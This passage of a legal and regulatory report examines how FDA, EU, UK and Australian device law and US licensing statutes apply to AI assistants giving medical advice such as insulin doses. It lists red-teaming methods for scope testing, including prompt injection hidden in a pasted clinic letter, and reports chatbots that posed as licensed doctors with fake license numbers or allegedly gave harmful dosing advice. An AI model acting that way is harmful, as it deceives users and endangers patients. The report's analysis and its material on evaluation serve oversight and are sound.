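- *Agentic competence.* If it carries out tasks with other software, it notices when a tool fails and checks with a human before doing anything irreversible (A.1).

FDA does not expect every device to need all ten. The company would test the finished product as users will get it, "and not the foundation model standing alone." Clinical confirmation might then mean running the product on old patient records, running it in a clinic with its answers hidden from staff, testing it with actors as patients, having clinicians judge real cases, or conducting a prospective study. Where no single answer is correct, FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice.

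The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterward. Innolitics strongly favors this approach, arguing that a study before launch covers only one version of a model. Monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted, but by then some patients will already have relied on the wrong answers.

### Staying in scope

Of the ten, element S.2, *scope maintenance and boundary adherence*, comes closest to the problem of an assistant that does more than its maker says. Testers try to get the product to do something outside its intended role. They may use:

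- adversarial prompts, such as a claim to be a nurse or a request dressed up as fiction;
- *prompt injection*, in which instructions to the model are hidden in something it reads, such as a pasted clinic letter;
- emotional manipulation, such as a plea that a parent will die without an answer;
- a long conversation that moves out of scope a little at a time.

The product also fails if it refuses too much, so a company can't pass by training its model to reject any message that contains the word "insulin."

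An authorized device's scope comes from its cleared use. In 2024, the head of Innolitics told developers to restrict their products so that users could not turn a cleared device into ChatGPT. General assistants have the opposite problem, because users can get them to act something like a medical device.

An evaluator could still run S.2 on a general assistant by treating its declared role as its scope. If the company says that the assistant explains health information but does not diagnose or treat, the tests would measure how much effort it takes to get a diagnosis or a dose. This would check guardrails that the company might otherwise just assert. If the assistant gives a dose on the first plain request, the declared role is a poor description of the product. The company has a fair case that it tried to prevent dosing advice if getting a dose takes prolonged pleading and a forged clinic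 letter.

The weak point is the wording of the declared role. "Not for diagnosis or treatment" clearly permits the first insulin answer and excludes the fourth, but it is unclear whether it excludes the second and third. The score would depend partly on where the evaluator drew that line, so two evaluators could report quite different failure rates for the same assistant.

### What the comments said about the axes

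The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-axis idea but objects to how FDA would use the grid. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, foundation model developers and health systems. It agrees that "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive, and it wants FDA to weigh both unnecessary escalation and failure to escalate.

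The Chamber wants FDA to decide whether each function is a device before placing it on the grid. It also warns against letting the grid become an unofficial replacement for the existing device classes. Covington had noted that it is unclear how the grid relates to those classes.

The Chamber also finds the boundary between "non-directive" and "action-directing" too vague, and asks for objective criteria with worked examples. But it doesn't want sharp lines between categories, because companies would design around those lines instead of the actual risk. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict because the clearest criteria are also the easiest to game. If the word "should" triggered stricter requirements, companies would delete it. A set of graded examples, like the four insulin answers, would probably work better than a definition.

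Finally, the Chamber argues that FDA should not presume that a function is riskier because a patient uses it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The distinction is sensible, but an assistant that tells a patient how much insulin to take tonight falls on the riskier side of it. The change is immediate and no professional reviews the answer before the patient injects, so the function is near the top of the risk scale under both the Chamber's test and FDA's.

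Provider groups focused on who should be responsible for the safety and performance of these products. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want FDA to hold technology companies responsible, because the makers are best placed to evaluate the products. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation. The American Hospital Association sent its recommendations on the last day, according to *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, a 2026 article in AHA News.

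The activity axis of FDA's grid treats supervised action as safer than autonomous action, which assumes that the supervising clinician will catch mistakes. If software makers are better placed than anyone else to evaluate their software, as the providers argue, a clinician's supervision may reduce risk less than the grid implies.

### Can a risk scale help decide what is a device?

FDA built the scale to grade products that are already devices, so using it to identify devices risks circular reasoning. How directive a product is also doesn't determine whether it is a device. A cardiovascular risk score is non-directive, yet FDA uses it as an example in a paper about devices. WHOOP's wristband displayed a blood pressure estimate without telling anyone what to do, and FDA still called the feature a device. Conversely, a hiking app that displays "get off the ridge, lightning is coming" gives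 a specific, urgent, life-or-death instruction but has no medical purpose.

So no score, high or low, can prove whether something is a device. Some lawyers nevertheless advise clients to consider directiveness at this first stage. Hall Render tells companies deciding whether a function is a device to consider its realistic outputs and whether it directs or takes action, as well as their own claims. Crowell & Moring goes further and urges companies that had concluded their tools were outside FDA's jurisdiction to reconsider. FDA's paper does not include that advice, and law firms have some interest in clients reconsidering, but the advice fits the intended-use rules, under which design and circumstances count as evidence.

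Directiveness can help in two places. The first is the exclusions, where existing policy already covers it in other words. FDA thinks a specific treatment directive goes beyond supporting a professional's judgment, and its wellness policy rules out outputs that guide specific clinical action. Grading an assistant's answers for directiveness would give a regulator much of the evidence needed to apply either test.

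The second is intent. A dose named in one odd conversation may be an accident of training. If an assistant names personal doses in response to most plain requests, and the company knows this and releases the next version without changing it, the behavior starts to look like a design choice. Like usage data, evidence of directiveness would be strongest alongside other evidence, because it describes what an output does and not why the company built the assistant that way.

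The harm axis is more useful for setting priorities. A regulator with a small staff should examine answers about insulin and chest pain before answers about poison ivy. But as FDA learned in the vitamin case, possible harm does not by itself establish a medical purpose.

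## How UK, EU and Australian law treat the maker's stated purpose

In the EU, the UK and Australia, whether a product is regulated as a medical device depends on its *intended purpose*. The US equivalent is intended use, which regulators can infer from design and circumstances as well as from words. In the EU and the UK, intended purpose depends more on the manufacturer's own statements, so a disclaimer is more likely to keep an AI assistant outside device regulation there than in the US. Australia interprets the term much more broadly.

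### The EU definition

Article 2(12) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose as the use indicated by the manufacturer's data on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales materials or statements, and in the clinical evaluation, which is the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical evidence (Cuatrecasas, *Is my product a medical device*, 2026). All of these sources come from the manufacturer, and the definition does not mention the product's design, the place of sale or customers' habits.

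Under Article 2(1), a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease.

A disclaimer is only one of the manufacturer's statements, though, and OpenAI's advertisement about urgent care would count alongside its disclaimer for ChatGPT Health.

### Brain Products and the limits of a disclaimer

The EU's Court of Justice decided the leading case on disclaimers, *Brain Products*, in November 2012. Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012) describes the facts. A Dutch company, BioSemi, sold a system called ActiveTwo that recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. BioSemi sold it to researchers who studied healthy volunteers, and the company's website described it as "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease."

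Brain Products, a competitor, sold similar equipment for clinical use with the CE marking that EU law requires on medical devices. It argued that ActiveTwo needed the marking too, because people could use it for diagnosis. The court disagreed and held that nobody can require a product to be certified as a medical device if its manufacturer has not conceived it for medical purposes.

The dispute then returned to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH), which ruled for BioSemi in *Messgerät II* (2013) and explained when such a disclaimer works. The maker of a product with both medical and non-medical uses can limit it to the non-medical ones if the limit is clear to the intended audience and not arbitrary. The maker's case is stronger if a non-medical use is easy to imagine.

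BioSemi easily met these conditions. Its buyers were scientists who knew electrophysiology and would understand the restriction. ActiveTwo also could not be used for diagnosis as sold, because a technically skilled buyer would have had to install a conversion program and add another company's diagnostic software.

A general assistant has obvious non-medical uses, but the rest of the comparison is less favorable. Its audience is the public, who may not read a notice as a clear restriction when it sits beside a button for importing medical records. A user may also be able to get an insulin dose from it just by asking.

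In *Brain Products*, an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice before it rules, suggested that a product clearly meant by its very nature solely for a medical purpose would be a device whatever its maker called it. Covington notes that the court did not take up this firmer limit on the maker's stated purpose.

### Snitem and software that checks doses

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, usually known as *Snitem*, applied the concept to software. France required a national certificate for programs that help doctors write prescriptions. Snitem, a trade group, and Philips France argued that France could not demand another approval for the programs that already carried the CE marking as medical devices.

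The court held that a program is a device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. A program that only stores patient records, or only repeats the contraindications in a drug's instructions, is not a device. When a product has several modules, only the medical ones need the CE marking.

Calculating tonight's insulin dose from a person's glucose readings is clearly on the medical side of that line. The French software also served doctors, and device law still covered it. A physician's request for a dose would therefore not bring the assistant within any exclusion like the American one for decision support.

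But nobody in *Snitem* doubted that the makers meant their software for prescribing. The court also said that the purpose "defined by the manufacturer" must be specifically medical, and that use in a medical setting is not enough. It relied on a 2007 recital, an explanatory clause in EU legislation, under which "software for general purposes" does not become a device when someone uses it in health care. The maker of a general assistant would certainly cite that recital, although its drafters almost certainly were not thinking of general software that recommends an insulin dose.

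### The wristband ruling of July 2026

On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice held in *Diagramm Halbach* that blank hospital wristbands were not medical devices, even though the manufacturer had promoted them with statistics on medical errors and a reminder to check that each patient gets the right drug and dose. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that a product is a device only if the manufacturer's statements about its use give it a medical purpose and it is objectively able to perform a medical function. The wristbands only identified patients, which a nameplate could do equally well.

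A general assistant that sets insulin doses would easily meet the functional part of the test. Sidley's *Is my product a medical device* lists suggesting a dose and ranking possible diagnoses among the functions that make software more likely to be a device.

Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) reads the functional test as working in both directions, so that it also stops manufacturers from escaping the rules by leaving out any medical purpose. Osborne Clarke likewise says that removing medical language will not take a real device outside the regulation. They may turn out to be right, but this case doesn't establish that. If a device needs both a medical purpose and a medical function, having the function cannot make up for lacking the purpose. The wristbands had medical-sounding advertising but no medical function, so the court did not have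 to decide how to treat an assistant that performs a medical function, such as setting doses, while its maker disclaims any medical purpose.

The EU's guidance on software doesn't fill the gap. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), from a group of national regulators, is not legally binding. Sobande's *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)* (2025) found that the June 2025 revision made meaningful clarifications, including on AI, but no substantive changes. The European Commission's (2025) proposal to revise the device rules still describes a device as something "intended by the manufacturer" for a medical purpose. In July 2026, Osborne Clarke still described draft revisions as pending.

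National regulators differ in how they describe the test for whether software is a medical device. The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Qualification as a medical device* bases the decision on the purpose "as stated by the manufacturer." The Finnish regulator Fimea, on its page *Software*, calls software a device when someone uses it to obtain information for diagnosing or treating an illness. Read literally, the Finnish wording would cover a general assistant whenever a user asked it about symptoms.

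### The UK's AI Airlock workshop

The UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also use the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material to determine a product's intended purpose. The wristband ruling does not bind courts in Great Britain, so the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has to work out separately how a stated purpose applies to language models.

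MHRA has been doing some of this in the AI Airlock, a program in which it and companies test how AI devices fare under current rules. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) announced the results of the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and involved seven AI technologies. That phase included a workshop on February 5, 2026, about the scope of intended purpose. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports what the delegates said and states that it is not an MHRA policy position. The delegates came from MHRA, the National Health Service (NHS), NICE (which assesses treatments for the NHS), industry and universities, and also included AI specialists and patient representatives. The PHG Foundation, which helped run the workshop, led the drafting of the report.

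They discussed two products built on language models:

- *TORTUS* listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, the lowest risk class. The difficulty was to find the point at which it stops documenting a consultation and starts supporting a diagnosis.
- *Nu* is a health coach from the online health care company Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool. Numan planned to have it explain users' own blood test results. Delegates thought Nu might reach the boundary once it interpreted a person's medical data, or claimed to do so, in order to manage, diagnose or treat a condition.

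The delegates looked for wording that separates medical from non-medical AI. They thought a maker's statement of purpose tended to imply a medical purpose if it used verbs such as "diagnose," "prescribe," "screen," "assess" and "estimate," or nouns such as "disorder" and "syndrome." They thought the same of outputs that inform users about dosage changes. They agreed that no single word determines whether a purpose is medical, since that also depends on who uses the output and who makes the decision. For example, advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they felt it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

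They also considered the wording of the model's answers. They thought "You have this disease" suggested that the model was a medical device, while "You may have this disease" did not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This distinction is weak because doctors routinely say "you may have" when diagnosing someone, and a company could train its model to add "may" to every sentence. The report itself explains that, when regulators sort devices into risk classes, an indicative diagnosis can count as "direct diagnosis" if the user is a layperson. That rule applies at a later stage, but the reason for it (a patient may have nobody else to confirm or reject the suggestion) seems just as relevant here.

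Another aim was to decide how a maker could support its stated purpose with objective evidence. The delegates felt that if a model gives definitive new information about someone's health, its actual functionality and risks should decide its status, and that the maker's stated intent or a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" would not be enough. They wanted makers to monitor internal performance data and outside sources, such as customer reviews, for signs that a product was being used beyond its purpose. They also warned against giving non-clinical tools names such as "Clinical Companion".

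For products near the boundary, delegates proposed a "Disqualification Statement," in which the maker explains why its product is not a device and how it stops the product from drifting into medical functions. The MHRA could not enforce the statement, because the product would be outside its powers. A regulator could still learn much more from it than from a disclaimer, particularly if the maker included test results.

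The reason appears in the report's introduction, which lists among the risks of these products that "the manufacturer's intent does not always determine the LLM's output," especially without guardrails. This was a premise of the discussion, not an experimental result, but it is a serious problem for a test based on stated purpose. A thermometer's label reliably describes what the thermometer does, but an AI assistant may set a dose even though the company sincerely wrote that it does not.

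Delegates also saw a commercial risk in adding strong guardrails to a regulated tool, because its users may move to a general assistant that has none. They strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, but the report describes no legal way to enforce this.

### Australia's scribes and chatbots

Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), also starts from the manufacturer's intended purpose. Harradine (2026) calls this "critical" in a slide from *Software and AI compliance and reforms*. But in its guidance on AI scribes, which turn consultations into notes, the TGA says it also considers "how a reasonable user would use the product," given its design, functions and marketing.

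TGA adopted this approach after finding that scribes did more than their developers said. In its 2025 report, quoted in RACGP's *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, TGA noted that developers described their scribes as only summarizing clinical notes, but users reported that the scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned. TGA concluded that this functionality indicated a medical device and that companies were potentially supplying scribes illegally. After a year of talks with suppliers, it announced that it would move to compliance action, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

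The TGA does not accept a general disclaimer if the maker also makes medical claims or the product has features consistent with a medical device. In one of its examples, a company promotes a scribe as purely administrative and states that it makes no clinical suggestions, but the scribe has an "insights" option that suggests diagnoses and treatments, and the sales material discusses this option. The TGA says the scribe is a medical device and that an on-screen notice does not negate the option's purpose. It expects makers to reduce foreseeable misuse through design before they turn to warnings.

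In another example, the TGA treats a scribe that only summarizes as a medical device because its maker says it guides diagnosis and treatment planning. So in Australia, a maker's claims can bring a product under device law, but its disclaimers often can't keep it out. The same scribe might fall outside EU device law after the wristband ruling, because it would also need an objective medical function.

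For chatbots inside scribes, the guidance distinguishes between helping users find information and generating new clinical conclusions or recommendations that the practitioner had not identified. A separate review of consumer chatbots was still being scoped in July 2026. Harradine's slide on health chatbots describes them as having "medical device functionality without evaluation of safety or effectiveness," though another slide says only that their functionality may meet the definition of a medical device. The review aims to have suppliers either remove such functions or enter the product on the national register before continuing to supply it. The TGA has not said that this covers every general assistant, but its reasoning about scribes would fit an assistant that names insulin doses.

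### The insulin question in four legal systems

In the insulin example, suppose the assistant names a dose for the patient even though the company's terms say the assistant is not for diagnosis or treatment.

| | Main evidence of purpose | Can a disclaimer decide the matter? | Is the dosing function a device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The maker's statements, plus an objective medical function | Yes, if it is clear, not arbitrary and consistent with the maker's other statements | Unclear; the function is medical, but the maker denies the purpose |
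| UK | Labelling, instructions and promotional material | Perhaps under the current rules; workshop delegates thought it should not | Unclear |
| Australia | Statements, features and how a reasonable user would use the product | No, if the product has device-like features | Probably |
| US | Any relevant evidence, including design and circumstances | No, but it counts as evidence | Depends on the other evidence of intent |

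In the EU, much depends on whether a court examines the whole assistant or only its dosing function. The assistant has many non-medical uses, so a disclaimer of medical purpose is not arbitrary. Recommending a specific dose has no non-medical use, and *Snitem* supports examining that function separately. But the makers of the French software in *Snitem* had divided it into defined modules, whereas the assistant's developer may never have decided to build a dosing module.

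The company's marketing could resolve the doubt. If the company advertised help with insulin, that would be a statement about use, and the disclaimer would contradict it. The role of design evidence, such as training on dosing questions, is less certain than in the US. Such evidence would help show what the assistant can do, but the EU definition of intended purpose does not list it.

When a physician asks the question, Australia's exemption for decision support software might apply, but exempt software is still a medical device and is excused only from registration. In its scribe guidance, the TGA limits the exemption to software whose only purpose is to make recommendations to professionals and which does not analyze information from another medical device. A general assistant fails the first condition, and if it analyzes glucose readings from a meter, it would seem to fail the second.

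### Should the maker's word decide?

The best argument for a test based on the maker's statements is predictability, as it is for the American proposal to count only claims. The Advocate General in *Brain Products* worried that without such a test nobody could market products designed for research, according to William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*. A lawyer quoted in Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* (2012) said that under a more literal reading of the old EU rules, toothbrushes and false nails could count as medical devices. The test also lets regulators in different countries read the same documents, which matters in a single market.

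A common objection to a test based on the maker's stated purpose is that companies can easily avoid it. Australia's AI scribes show that this is a practical concern, since developers described their products as administrative while users were receiving suggested diagnoses. A company can also benefit from being less candid. If two assistants give the same insulin advice and only one company admits that its product does so, only that company has to prove that the advice is safe.

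The Advocate General expected little abuse because hospitals and clinics consistently buy only certified products. (Building Better Healthcare prints this passage as part of the court's ruling, but it appears to come from the opinion.) That was a sensible assumption about a machine for recording brain signals, but people who use a chat assistant at home don't have the protection of a purchasing department that checks for a CE marking.

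## When advice becomes the practice of medicine

Device law regulates products, while state licensing statutes regulate the people who give care and forbid anyone without a license from diagnosing, treating or prescribing. These statutes depend much less than device law does on what a seller says about a product. For example, a man who sets broken bones in his garage is practicing medicine even if he posts a sign denying it.

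Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act defines medicine and surgery by their aims, "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man," as quoted by the law firm Cooley (2026). Read literally, this definition would cover everyday health advice, such as a parent telling a child to eat vegetables, so whether someone has practiced medicine depends in large part on what they did.

Suppose that a neighbor with no license looks at a week of high morning glucose readings and tells someone with diabetes to take 24 units of long-acting insulin tonight instead of 22. That changes a patient's treatment, which is medicine on any sensible reading. Starting with "I'm not a doctor" would answer a charge of impersonating one, but not a charge of practicing without a license. An assistant that names the dose does the same thing for the patient. (Nobody is likely to prosecute the neighbor for one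 remark, but an assistant could give such answers to thousands of people a night.)

A textbook that explains how doctors adjust insulin is different, because it has no patient.

California gives one kind of disclaimer some legal effect. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), from a suit against OpenAI, describes a statutory exemption for some unlicensed practitioners, who must tell clients that they have no license. They lose the exemption if they recommend stopping a prescribed drug, or if they willfully diagnose and treat someone in circumstances that risk serious harm. Too much insulin can kill, so an answer about insulin dosing might not qualify for the exemption even with a perfect disclaimer.

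### The word "person"

Legislatures wrote these statutes for humans, but ChatGPT is not a person and can't hold a license. Pennsylvania's act, for example, makes it "unlawful for any person to practice, or attempt to offer to practice," medicine without a license, as quoted in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which began a suit against a chatbot company.

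California's attorney general advised in January 2025 that only humans can hold a medical license and that license holders cannot delegate the practice of medicine to AI, according to IBTimes UK. Under this advice, a hospital should not let software treat its patients, but it is unclear whether software that answers a patient directly is practicing medicine. A company could argue that it isn't, because only humans can practice medicine.

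OpenAI has already made this argument about law. The insurer Nippon Life sued it in March 2026 for $10.3 million, alleging that ChatGPT helped a woman file dozens of meritless motions after she had settled a disability claim. OpenAI replied in a filing that ChatGPT is not a person and does not have or use "any degree of legal knowledge or skill" (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026).

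The second half of that reply would be awkward to repeat about medicine. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that OpenAI promoted a model in May 2026 by saying that more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 700,000 responses. Ignorance also makes little sense as a defense to a licensing charge, since states license doctors largely to keep out people who don't know medicine.

The first half is stronger, but the law often treats a company as a person. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes two Illinois statutes on unlicensed legal practice, one from the mid-1800s that covers unlicensed persons and one from 1917 that bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish thinks the 1917 law is the obvious fit, but Nippon Life sued only under the older one. The case was still pending in October 2026. If OpenAI wins, it might be because Nippon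 Life chose the older law, and the ruling might then have little bearing on medicine.

If a startup turns a general model into a diabetes coach and the coach recommends 24 units of insulin, the startup is the most natural party to treat as practicing medicine, because it chose the task and recruited the patients. A developer that offers its own assistant to the public both builds the model and deploys it. In either case, no one at the company chooses the dose or even knows that someone asked. To find that the company was practicing medicine, a court would have to accept that a company can do so through software that no one is monitoring.

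The remaining answer is that nobody is practicing medicine. Mixon, a managing attorney at a California appeals court, warns in *The practice nobody licensed* (2026) that accepting the same answer for law could amount to abolishing the legal profession. But this is an argument about consequences, and a judge could reply that filling the gap is the legislature's job.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* would treat the Nippon Life dispute as a product liability case instead. Under its approach, the line between providing information and practicing a profession depends on what a system is built to do, not on its accuracy or disclaimers. This avoids having to apply the word "person" to an AI system, but it brings back the difficulty of inferring a system's purpose from its design when it was built to answer almost any question.

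### New laws against a title, a claim or a function

Several legislatures have started to fill the gap. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), or AB 489, took effect on January 1, 2026. Earlier California law on false medical titles explicitly covered only individuals or corporations misrepresented as providers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). AB 489 makes those bans enforceable against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses a forbidden term in its "advertising or functionality." It also prohibits any term or phrase implying that the system's advice comes from a licensed human.

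AB 489 bans titles and claims. A licensing board could show a violation with an advertisement or a transcript, and the law doesn't require proof that the chatbot fooled or hurt anyone. Each use of a banned title or claim is a separate violation, so a chatbot that signs ten messages "Dr. Lee, MD" could produce ten violations. But a chatbot that tells a user how much insulin to inject by saying "I'm not a doctor, but take 24 units tonight" makes no forbidden claim, so its company could still comply fully with AB 489.

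Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, also from 2025, no individual, corporation or entity may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act defines therapy by function, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioral health. Because the act names corporations, a company can't avoid liability by arguing that its software is not a person. The state could use as evidence a transcript in which an assistant identifies panic disorder and plans a month of exercises to treat it. After a hearing, the state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm.

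The maker's claims still matter in Illinois because the act exempts self-help materials and educational resources that "do not purport to offer therapy." The maker of a general assistant would surely rely on this exemption. Six weeks of replies tailored to one person's panic attacks don't much resemble a self-help book, but the act doesn't define self-help materials.

An Associated Press story, published in The Star as *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape* (2025), reported that many of the new state laws don't cover chatbots like ChatGPT, which their makers don't explicitly market for therapy. This is less certain in Illinois, because the word "provide" covers a company that performs therapy without advertising it. The outcome there probably depends on how broadly a court reads the exception.

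More states passed laws on AI therapy chatbots in 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Counts vary, partly because these laws do different things. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) includes only laws available on official sites and counts six, including Utah but not Colorado or Maine.

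Tennessee bans AI systems from claiming to be qualified mental health professionals but does not ban chatbots, according to Appalach-AI's *Tennessee Bans AI Mental Health Chatbots*, so counting bans by headline can mislead. Quartz (2026) reports that Utah chose disclosure over a ban and that Nevada's ban carries fines of up to $15,000. Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*. Becker's companion list, *6 states regulating AI in mental health*, covers Colorado, and Digital Health Insights quotes Vermont's law.

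| Law | What it targets | What would show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 489 | Titles and claims | An advertisement or message implying a health care license |
| Tennessee | A claim | A system's statement that it is a qualified mental health professional |
| Illinois, Nevada, Maine | A function | A transcript in which software treats someone's mental health without a professional |
| Vermont | A function, except in approved studies | The same, outside such a study |
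| Colorado | A function and a claim | Unlicensed psychotherapy, or marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a licensed therapist |
| Utah | Nondisclosure | A mental health chatbot that doesn't tell users it isn't human |

Rhode Island's law, similar to Vermont's, takes effect in January 2027. Apart from AB 489, every law in the table concerns mental health. None of them would stop an assistant from setting an insulin dose if it says it has no medical license. To act against that, a state would have to use its old medical practice statute.

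### A psychiatrist called Emilie

On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, seeking to apply the state's old statute to a chatbot. The company's Character.AI service lets users create and talk to chatbot characters. The Shapiro Administration called the suit the first of its kind announced by a governor.

According to the petition, a state investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the character he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. It mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked if it could assess whether medication might help, it replied that it technically could because doing so was "within my remit as a Doctor." It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. By mid-April, the character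 had about 45,500 user interactions.

Pennsylvania alleges that the company practices medicine by *allowing* the character to hold itself out as a licensed doctor while it talks to the public. The state accuses the company rather than the character to address the problem of the word "person." The state also doesn't have to find a harmed patient, because the act lets a court stop unlawful practice without proof of injury.

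Character.AI's defense is that its characters are fictional and for entertainment, and that every chat carries "prominent disclaimers," according to Alston & Bird (2026). The firm thinks this defense may be hard to sustain against claims as specific as Emilie's. Giving a license number weakens a notice that everything is made up, because the number's only obvious use is to persuade someone that the license is real. On the other hand, the investigator asked the character whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, and a fictional doctor would say yes.

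Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, so the user could also be considered the one practicing medicine. The user wrote the role, the company's model generated the fake license number, and the company made both available to the public. The company looks like the better target because only it could stop every character on the site from doing this.

Pennsylvania has asked for a preliminary injunction, but no ruling had appeared by early December 2026. *Pennsylvania sues AI chatbot as state lawmakers wrestle with stricter regulations* (Downard, 2026) reports that the case is going ahead while the federal government tries to limit state regulation of AI in favor of a national standard.

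Characters on sites other than Character.AI also claim to be licensed doctors. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reports that the news organization Spotlight PA got false Pennsylvania license numbers from characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. Where no ready-made doctor was available, the reporter wrote a description to generate one. The results show how little these sites did to prevent characters from claiming to be licensed, but they are weaker evidence that ordinary users meet fake doctors by accident.

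Texas has also investigated Character.AI over chatbots posing as mental health professionals, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. In June 2025, a group of consumer, privacy and labor organizations had asked attorneys general and licensing boards in all 50 states to look into "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, according to *Coalition alleges that AI therapy chatbots are practicing medicine without a license* (2025).

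Emilie claimed a clinical role despite a disclaimer in the small print. General assistants usually present the opposite problem, since an assistant asked about insulin may say it isn't a doctor and then do a doctor's work by recommending a dose. A regulator who searched transcripts for false titles would find Emilie's claim but overlook that recommendation. The Pennsylvania case could be won on the false license alone, without deciding whether Emilie's remarks about depression were medical practice. Such a ruling would help little against an assistant that never claims a license.

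### Private suits over ChatGPT's advice

Private plaintiffs are raising that second question. Scott Winters sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, he alleges that from June 2024 ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a "personalized recovery plan." He also alleges that it told him symptoms such as dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. In July 2025 he nearly died of a blood clot in his lungs, which his doctors attributed to the long immobility that resulted from the chatbot's advice.

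Winters can invoke the licensing statute without a prosecutor. Under California's evidence code, a court presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute exists to prevent that kind of harm, and the victim is someone the statute protects. OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that it took due care. But Winters must first establish that OpenAI was practicing medicine, which the complaint mostly asserts rather than supports.

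The complaint also invokes AB 489, but this claim looks weak. Winters was injured almost six months before the law took effect. The complaint argues that ChatGPT implied it had a license by assessing his condition with a professional's confidence, but AB 489 prohibits terms, letters and phrases that imply a license, and a confident tone is none of these. If tone were enough, the law's ban on false claims would also cover confident medical answers.

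Two other suits are closer to the insulin example because they involve drugs. One, filed in May 2026 over a fatal overdose, alleges that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license by recommending doses (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). In the other, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering her off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If the tapering allegation is true, ChatGPT made a treatment decision about a named drug for one patient.

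OpenAI's usage policy may come up in these cases. According to the Winters complaint, the company changed it in October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT for personalized medical advice without a licensed professional. A person who asks how much insulin to take tonight would then violate the policy, even if the model answers. But licensing law puts the duty on whoever gives the treatment, so prohibiting the question does little to protect a company whose product keeps answering it.

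### Protecting patients or protecting professionals?

Critics often object that licensing laws protect people who already have licenses. AB 489 is open to this objection because both of its sponsors have members who could lose work to AI. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) lists the sponsors as the California Medical Association, which represents doctors, and the union SEIU California.

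That is a reason to read AB 489 carefully, but the law gives doctors little protection from competition. Under AB 489, an assistant may give unlimited free medical advice as long as it doesn't pretend that a licensed human is giving it. Patients have an obvious interest in knowing whether a licensed human is advising them.

The objection is stronger against bans on a function. Someone who can't afford a therapist, or has waited months for one, may find a chatbot better than nothing. The head of Earkick, a mental health chatbot app, told the Associated Press that millions of people use these tools and are "not going back." She has a commercial interest in this claim, but some apps did block users in states with bans, and those users may have moved to a general assistant not designed for therapy.

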